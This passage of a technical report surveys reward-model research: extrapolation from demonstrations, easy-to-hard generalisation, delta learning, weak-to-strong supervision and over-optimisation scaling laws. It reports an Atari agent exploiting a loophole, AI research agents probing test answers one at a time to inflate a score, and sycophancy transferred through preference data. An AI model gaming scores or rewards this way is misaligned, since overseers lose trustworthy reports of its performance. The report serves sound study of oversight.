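Return is the total true reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The reward model's largest error in any situation is ε, and d measures how much the trained agent's behaviour differs from the best possible agent's. The theorem covers reward models that are weighted sums of features.

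Suppose γ is 0.99, the best possible return is 10 and the demonstrations average 4, so the left side is 6. If the reward model's error never exceeds 0.02, the error term is 4, and the condition holds as long as d is below 2. If the demonstrations average 8 instead, the left side is 2, which is less than the error term, so the same reward model gives no guarantee. Improvement is therefore easier to guarantee over a poor demonstrator than over a good one.

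The error ε covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached, and comparing the demonstrations cannot confirm that it is small in those. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may improve without meeting it.

The same paper introduced D-REX, which needs no human rankings. An agent imitates the demonstrations, then repeats the task with more and more random actions mixed in. D-REX ranks the runs by how few random actions they contain and learns a reward from that ranking. Its agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, although the Qbert agent again exploited a loophole. In every game except Pong, they also did better than agents rewarded only for staying alive, so the learned rewards captured more than survival.

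### From easy problems to hard ones

In a related test with language models, developers train a reward model on easy problems and use it to judge solutions to hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained models and reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3, and provided only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

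They then used the reward models to train a model with seven billion parameters on the hard questions. It solved 34.0% of a test set covering all five levels, while the best model of the same size trained to imitate worked solutions from every level solved 31.4%. For a model with 34 billion parameters, using a reward model to choose among 1,024 solutions raised accuracy to 52.5%. A plain majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for models of that size trained on the easy problems.

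Part of the explanation is probably that solutions to hard problems consist of steps much like those in easy ones. Sun and colleagues relied on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole. A reward model that can check a line of algebra in an easy problem can often check one in a hard problem too. But hard problems usually need more steps, which gives the reward model more chances to make an error. If it scores each step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores every step correctly in 90% of five-step solutions but only 67% of twenty-step solutions.

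*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Training on easy examples gave 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard examples did, but the share may begin to fall when the hard examples are much harder than the easy ones. The researchers could not rule out that the models had memorised some of the hard answers in earlier training.

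Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and in mathematics a correct answer means the same thing at every level of difficulty. The studies do not show that a reward model trained on competent essays can recognise a brilliant one, because a brilliant essay may have qualities that no merely competent essay has.

More recent tests show that judges often fail to recognise correct answers to hard problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, asked 15 language models to judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no answer key, and they accepted a smaller share of correct solutions as problems got harder. A judge often tried to solve the problem itself and rejected solutions that disagreed with its own answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake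 in the judge's own working. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic judges, describes a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

These judges were general language models following instructions, not reward models trained on comparisons. But this type of failure matters for preference training, where the judge may reject a correct solution that no earlier model could have found.

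### How accuracy changes as outputs improve

Researchers at Anthropic measured this effect in an early chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between answers. The predicted probabilities of a model trained only on choices about helpfulness closely matched the crowdworkers' choices on similar answers, but accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers had high scores.

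They suggested three possible reasons. Telling good answers apart may take more ability, the data contained few excellent answers, and two answers with high scores are likely to be close in quality. That closeness would lower accuracy even if the reward model's ranking extended perfectly to better answers.

The researchers trained a final reward model on comparisons of answers from the starting model, answers selected by a reward model (usually the best of 16), and answers from policies trained with RLHF. It predicted 74% of the choices in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. A lack of examples is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the training data included more helpfulness comparisons of the selected answers than of the starting model's. Accuracy probably fell from 74% to 70% mostly because the selected answers were harder to compare.

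Missing examples caused a different problem with harmful requests. The crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and then chosen the more harmful of its two answers to continue the conversation, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent answer would be. Many early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a skilled negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the person to drop it.

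As models improve, their remaining mistakes also become harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the two models on problems that both had sometimes got wrong, so the gap does not simply reflect harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

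Suppose this judge accepts every correct solution and has to choose between a correct and an incorrect one, guessing when it accepts both. It would choose correctly 84% of the time with the weaker model's solutions and 58.5% of the time with the stronger model's. On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o, a better judge, gave little more improvement than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Most such measurements use fixed sets of outputs, as *Checking the Checkers* points out, whereas the outputs change during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is an encouraging exception. It calibrated a judge on answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and then left the judge unchanged while training a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below Qwen's true accuracy. The judge never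 began to overrate Qwen, even though its calibration had included none of Qwen's answers.

This shows that a judge's scores can remain reliable on a new model's answers. It is weaker evidence that they remain reliable on better answers, because Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, the training run was short, and the model may not have surpassed the four used for calibration.

Other reward models do misjudge particular sources. *CHARM* (2025) compared reward models' scores with human votes in Chatbot Arena and found that the reward models overrated some language models' answers. It used the Arena results for two language models to calculate a correction, which also brought the scores closer to human preferences for language models not used in the calculation. This suggests that a small amount of human data can correct some errors in outputs well beyond those it covers.

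### Errors among the best outputs

Errors among excellent outputs do more harm than errors among poor ones, because training makes excellent outputs more common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed this mathematically. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty writes each output with a probability proportional to:

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

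If the reward is an output's rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the top-ranked output by about 22,000 relative to the bottom-ranked one. The trained policy draws 63% of its outputs from the top tenth of the reward model's ranking and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth. Reordering the bottom tenth would therefore have almost no effect on the policy.

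Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for how often the trained policy's output beats one from the starting model:

win rate = ∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

Here g(u) is the true rank of the output that the reward model ranks at u. If the ranking is perfect, g(u) = u. The formula gives the following win rates for four rankings. Optimization gets stronger from left to right, and the KL divergence is the same for every ranking in a column.

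| Reward model's ranking | β = 1 (KL 0.04) | β = 0.2 (KL 0.65) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 58% | 81% | 98% |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 57% | 79% | 98% |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 58% | 80% | 92% |
| Top half in reverse order | 56% | 63% | 52% |

Training hardly suffers when a reward model ranks the bottom half of outputs in reverse order, but when it reverses the top half, training helps at first and then loses most of the gains, as in over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model could misrank most outputs and still come close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence, as long as it ranked the top tenth correctly.

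The win rates in the table can understate the harm of reversing only the top tenth, because they compare the policy with the starting model, which is easy to beat. The win rate never falls below 90%, however strongly the policy is optimized. If quality follows a bell curve, an output at the 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above average, while one at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 above. A reward model that misranks the top tenth can therefore keep a policy's outputs far below the best it could produce while its win rate stays high.

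The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, though the reward may rank worse answers above better ones. It therefore does not cover a reward model that gives two equally good answers different scores because one is longer.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve the ranking of the best answers by showing a judge examples of excellent work. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each prompt, and in most versions of the method revised it after comparing pairs of answers. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro or a wider group of strong models. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics while the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base.

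The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one the researchers trained, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better, when both came from the stronger model and when both came from the weaker one.

| Basis for the rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement, stronger model's answers | Agreement, weaker model's answers |
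|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Excellent examples improved agreement on the stronger model's answers by up to nine percentage points, and on the weaker model's by up to four. The researchers counted every tie as a disagreement, so agreement below 50% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. In one medical case, only one of two excellent answers mentioned the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, but the answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about it.

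GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also chose the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics conveyed its own preferences. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect of better examples. The trained models also improved on tests with criteria written by experts. On HealthBench, a medical test, the score rose from 0.300 with rubrics based only on prompts to 0.351 with rubrics based on varied excellent answers.

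These gains came from higher-quality examples that stronger models supplied, not from extending a ranking beyond the quality of the training examples. A developer training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to supply them. It could still get better examples from its own model, for instance by letting the model think for longer or rewrite its answers.

Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit when they added 5,000 excellent answers from other models to an ordinary reward model's training data, which already had 5,000 answers from the policy's own starting model. They suspect that such a reward model learns superficial differences between the sources unless it has far more data, and they cite other researchers who succeeded with up to 20 million examples.

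### What new comparisons add

The most direct remedy is to ask raters to compare the improved policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for roughly five weeks. Each time, they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its answers, added these to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, they compared two policies trained on equal amounts. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of answers selected by a reward model, and 15,000 of answers from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Adding comparisons of better answers therefore improved the policy more than adding comparisons of the starting model's answers.

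Meta adopted a similar routine for Llama 2. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version's answers before each round of training. Its developers said they did this because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so new comparisons of the latest policy's answers may cover only a narrow range. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this problem by collecting answers from several versions of the policy at once.

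Researchers have also tried to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy writes more often than the starting model did, so an answer that is now ten times as likely counts ten times as much. The method improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. It cannot help with an excellent answer that the starting model would almost never have written, because the old data contain nothing like it.

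In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the reward model access to the policy's internal activity and updated the reward model throughout training. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over one standard training method. But the updates used the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected examples. If the reward model scored the worse answer higher, the update would reinforce the mistake, whereas a human rater could correct it.

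No experiment described here shows how far above the quality of its training data a language reward model can reliably rank outputs. In the most favourable games, T-REX's rankings extended to several times the best demonstrated score, but better play in those games mostly meant more of what the demonstrations already showed. Sun and colleagues' reward models still worked on mathematics problems up to two difficulty levels above those they were trained on. There is much less evidence that reward models can rank outputs on kinds of quality absent from their training comparisons.

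Collecting new comparisons after each round of training makes this less important, because each reward model has to extrapolate only a short way. If a reward model stays reliable for half a standard deviation above its training outputs, four rounds of training and relabelling could raise quality by two standard deviations. But in every round, raters would have to judge outputs better than any they had judged before. Once they could no longer tell which of two outputs was better, further comparisons would not extend the ranking.

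## Learning from comparisons between outputs weaker than the learner's own

When raters can no longer rank a model's best outputs, they may still rank weaker ones correctly. Suppose a model's essays usually contain two factual errors, and raters compare an essay with ten errors to one with six. Imitating the essay with six would make the model worse. But if the model learns from the comparison that fewer errors are better, it could start making fewer than two.

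Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, what the two answers in a comparison have in common largely cancels out, so the differences between them determine the direction of training.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta. They propose that there are naturally occurring pairs that meet two conditions:

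1. The preferred answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so imitating it harms the model or at best does not help.
2. Training on the comparison makes the model better than the preferred answer.

The hypothesis says only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails does not refute it.

To test it, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

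| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one 3-heading answer to another | 6.1 |

Preferring three headings to two met both conditions. In the last two rows, reversing the preference lowered the count and removing the difference left it almost unchanged, so the increase came from the direction of the preference.

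The trained model also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading. A reader who prefers three headings to two is unlikely to want 81, but the comparisons contained no information about where to stop. Training a model to imitate nine-heading answers also led to overshooting, so the problem is not unique to comparisons. New ratings would fix it in this case, because anyone can see that an answer has too many headings. Raters could not make the same correction if the model overshot on a quality they were unable to judge.

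### Matching a recipe with stronger supervisors

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had already fine-tuned on example answers. In the developers' recipe for the next stage, much larger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o scored them. The scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but, without judging individual answers, took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family.

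| Preference data | Preferred model's own average on 11 benchmarks | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. However, the model that wrote its preferred answers was about as good as Tülu on average and much better at competition mathematics, where it scored 63.1% to Tülu's 31.2%. Tülu may therefore have learned partly from a stronger model.

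The 1.5B model gives a cleaner test. It solved 66.2% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 76.0% for Tülu. Training Tülu to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its score to 79.8%. But even in this run, nearly two-fifths of the total gain across the benchmarks came from competition mathematics, where the 1.5B model was ahead of Tülu.

Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels for the best dataset matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on either set gave about the same result. A supervisor may therefore need to know only which of two sources is better on average. For example, someone who cannot assess two proofs might still know which author is more reliable.

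A larger quality gap between the two sources helps, but only up to a point. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse, and both paired a very strong model with another strong one. The researchers suspect that training on these pairings discouraged answers much better than Tülu's own.

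### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about logistic regression, a simple method that sorts points into two classes according to which side of a boundary they fall on. An arrow at right angles to the boundary describes each classifier. In their setting, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

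Two teachers label the same points, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels. On average, each training step moves the student's arrow in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. The stronger teacher's arrow extends further in the correct direction, so this difference always points partly that way, however poor both teachers are.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors, and the theorem requires the useful part of the difference to outweigh any part of those errors that reinforces the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so most pairs of teachers meet this condition. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

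The improvement can be very small. If the errors of the student and both teachers in this example are all unrelated, the student can reach only about 80.2% accuracy. With further training, its accuracy falls towards 57%, which is worse than either teacher. If the two teachers instead make their errors in the same direction, most of the errors cancel in the subtraction and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason to take both answers from the same family of models. But a misconception that both answers share also cancels, so the comparison does not correct it.

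The theorem shows that learning from two weaker teachers is possible, but it does not predict how much a real language model will gain, because such models are much more complicated than these classifiers.

### What else the difference contains

Two answers seldom differ only in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied what happens when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Let p and q be the shares of the two models' answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the preferred answer with this accuracy:

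accuracy = 1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not change this, so the student can match many of the preferences by copying the larger model's style.

In their experiments, data in which an AI judge ranked answers from many models raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, by 4.80 percentage points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. With one pair of Qwen models, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time, but other pairs had almost no difference in length and still gave poor results. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate the two models' answers well in one of these pairs and perfectly in another.

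These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success. The two groups used different students and mostly different pairs, but student size does not explain the conflict. Curci and colleagues also trained models with seven and eight billion parameters. Rather than remove the stylistic differences directly to see whether performance recovered, they drew answers from nine models without using a judge. This improved the average result for three of four students, but the average stayed well below the result with judged data.

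A model can also learn behaviour from a pair of answers when neither answer shows it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used delta learning for part of its training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of the model got worse when it was trained further to imitate reasoning from the larger model Qwen3-32B, but improved when it was trained to prefer that reasoning to reasoning from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

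Preference training raised the rate of abandoned answers from 12% to 32% in the seven-billion-parameter version that Blank and colleagues tested. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, but the researchers found no example of this in the training data. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and both answers in each handled the correction properly, so a person checking the pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong.

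It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from one answer being more correct than the other. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematics solutions from a smaller model. The larger model's score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when they trained it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, but it also rose, by less, when they reversed the preference. They conclude that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. That is plausible, but this experiment did not hold the quality of the reasoning constant, and a general effect of DPO could explain gains this small. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the preference removed the gains.

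### When a direction runs out

Training longer on outputs from the same pair of weaker models soon adds little. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its score rose from 50.7 to 53.7 after training on the best single pair, but four passes through the same data raised it only to 54.1. The researchers then trained separate copies on four different pairs and merged the resulting changes into one model, which scored 58.0 after about as many training steps in total as the four-pass run.

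The model seems to have learned different habits from different pairs. After training on one pair, it adapted its searches in 89% of sampled cases but verified information in only 5%. After training on another, it verified information in 76% but adapted its searches in only 15%. Merging these two gave 57% for adapting searches and 61% for verification. A model can therefore stop improving from one pair and still learn from others. Adding pairs does not always help, though. One further pair, from a family called ZeroSearch, lowered the score on one benchmark by 1.3 points, and mixing the four good pairs in a single training run gave a score of 52.8, below that of the best pair alone.

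Poor results can also have technical causes. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on the Olmo 3 pairs. Preference training at first lowered its accuracy. After its developers switched off a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the model's specialised parts, the training improved its answers and preserved its reasoning.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

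Delta learning uses weak models to supply answers, while weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weak model to supply the judgements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a way for OpenAI to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

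They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. The PGR does not reflect the size of the gap, so it would also be 0.6 if the three accuracies were 60%, 60.6%, and 61%.

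The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak.

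The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to this report's subject. The students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, and usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised this share by 10–20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

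A student can beat its supervisor if it fails to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version of this for an idealised student that is capable of representing the right answer:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the trained student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. A student that can copy every mistake ends up making the same predictions as the supervisor, so it is not guaranteed to do better. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training, then got worse as they began to learn the supervisors' errors.

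### AI agents work on the problem

The strongest results since then come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, in which AI agents did the research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked to raise the PGR on chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

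Several of the agents' methods combined the supervisor's labels with other evidence. One, with a PGR of 0.78, asked the untrained student which answer was better, used its replies to estimate where the supervisor was likely to be wrong, and corrected the labels accordingly. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched inside the student, without using any labels, for a signal that separated better answers from worse ones, and gave more weight to examples where this signal matched the supervisor's label.

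The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions without limit and see the resulting PGR, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, although the researchers say they detected and disqualified such entries. New tasks are a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer code, about double the human result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

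### Drawing out a skill and teaching one

Wen and colleagues explain the failure on code by noting that the second-best method relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and that the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics. The weak labels helped when the student already had most of the skill.

Burns and colleagues wanted a weak supervisor to elicit, or draw out, abilities the strong model already had, and did not expect it to teach the model new ones. A pretrained model may be able to tell good code from bad but not use that ability until training shows it which task to perform. Even flawed labels can show it the task. In one of their tests, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full fine-tuning, which suggests that they already had the skill.

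Teaching a model a new skill requires much more from the supervisor than drawing out a skill the model already has. In the backflip experiment, each of the raters' choices had to be informative about attempts the robot had only just learned to make. When a supervisor draws out an existing skill, the limit is the model's own ability.

The delta learning results fit either account. The model in the headings test could already write headings. Tülu may also have been able to solve more mathematics problems than it usually did, in which case training on pairs from weaker models made it use a better method more often. To show that this training taught it something new, researchers would have to find problems that it could not solve beforehand, even in a very large number of attempts, but could solve afterwards.

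### How well weak models stand in for people

A large model may copy a person's errors more easily than a small model's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less often with the mistakes of their small-model supervisors, even though training rewarded them for agreeing. But language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they can probably predict a person's mistakes better than a small model's. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a strong student could easily learn that preference, and the gains seen with small-model supervisors would shrink.

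Burns and colleagues also point out that their students' pretraining data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks well. The data would contain no such examples of abilities beyond any person's, so those abilities might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this worry in image recognition, where a student pretrained on unlabelled pictures still did much better than its weak supervisor. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found in similar image tests that the student closed much of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own ceiling only when that gap was small to begin with.

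Researchers in these studies also had correct labels to help them choose between methods. Wen and colleagues' agents depended on these labels for every score. Work that nobody can judge would have no such labels, so a developer could not tell a method that recovers 90% of the gap from one that makes the model worse. The developer could choose a method using tasks that people can check and hope that it also works on tasks they can't, but the second-best method's failure on code shows that it may not.

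Weak models may also be worse supervisors than people in some respects. A person can look up a fact, spend longer on a difficult case or decline to answer, while the weak models in these experiments labelled every example. Using human supervisors who know less than the model could show how much these differences matter. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those with weak models.

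## What happens when a model is optimised against a fallible judge

A strong student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can outperform the supervisor because it doesn't copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. Reinforcement learning offers less protection against a judge's mistakes, because the policy keeps generating new outputs and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common, including any that the judge has overrated.

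The judge may be the reward model or the people whose ratings trained it. New ratings can correct an error in the reward model unless the raters share that error.

### Optimising against a reward model

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes new ratings at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

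The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The starting policy scores 0. Roughly, a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

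The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach. The score falls back to 0 at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

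Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Larger reward models had a lower b, so the policy could improve for longer before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

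A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The six-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

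Random error alone would not produce these curves. The noisy judge described earlier slowed improvement but never reversed it, and Gao and colleagues prove a similar result. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, as in the earlier example of a reward model that measured only length.

New comparisons can therefore delay the fall in the gold score. If developers divide reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.36, and four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.24. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The gold model's labels would remain reliable because it defines the correct score, but human raters may find each round's outputs harder to judge.

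### How far more comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each possible answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve:

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with K limits how far the policy can shift towards better answers. The other part limits what the policy can learn from the comparisons. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

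With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise the limit to 4.45, and doubling it from 3.9 to 7.8 would take about 800 trillion comparisons. The limit never stops rising as data are added, but each further step needs many times more data than the last.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also suggests that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks over-optimisation and stopping sooner wastes information.

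The bound applies even if raters never make a mistake, so it does not measure their competence. It also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, which rules out the kind of extrapolation that let T-REX's agents outperform their demonstrations. Still, the experiments fit the bound closely, which is a reason to expect slow progress from adding comparisons of a fixed model's answers, as the experiments did.

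### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

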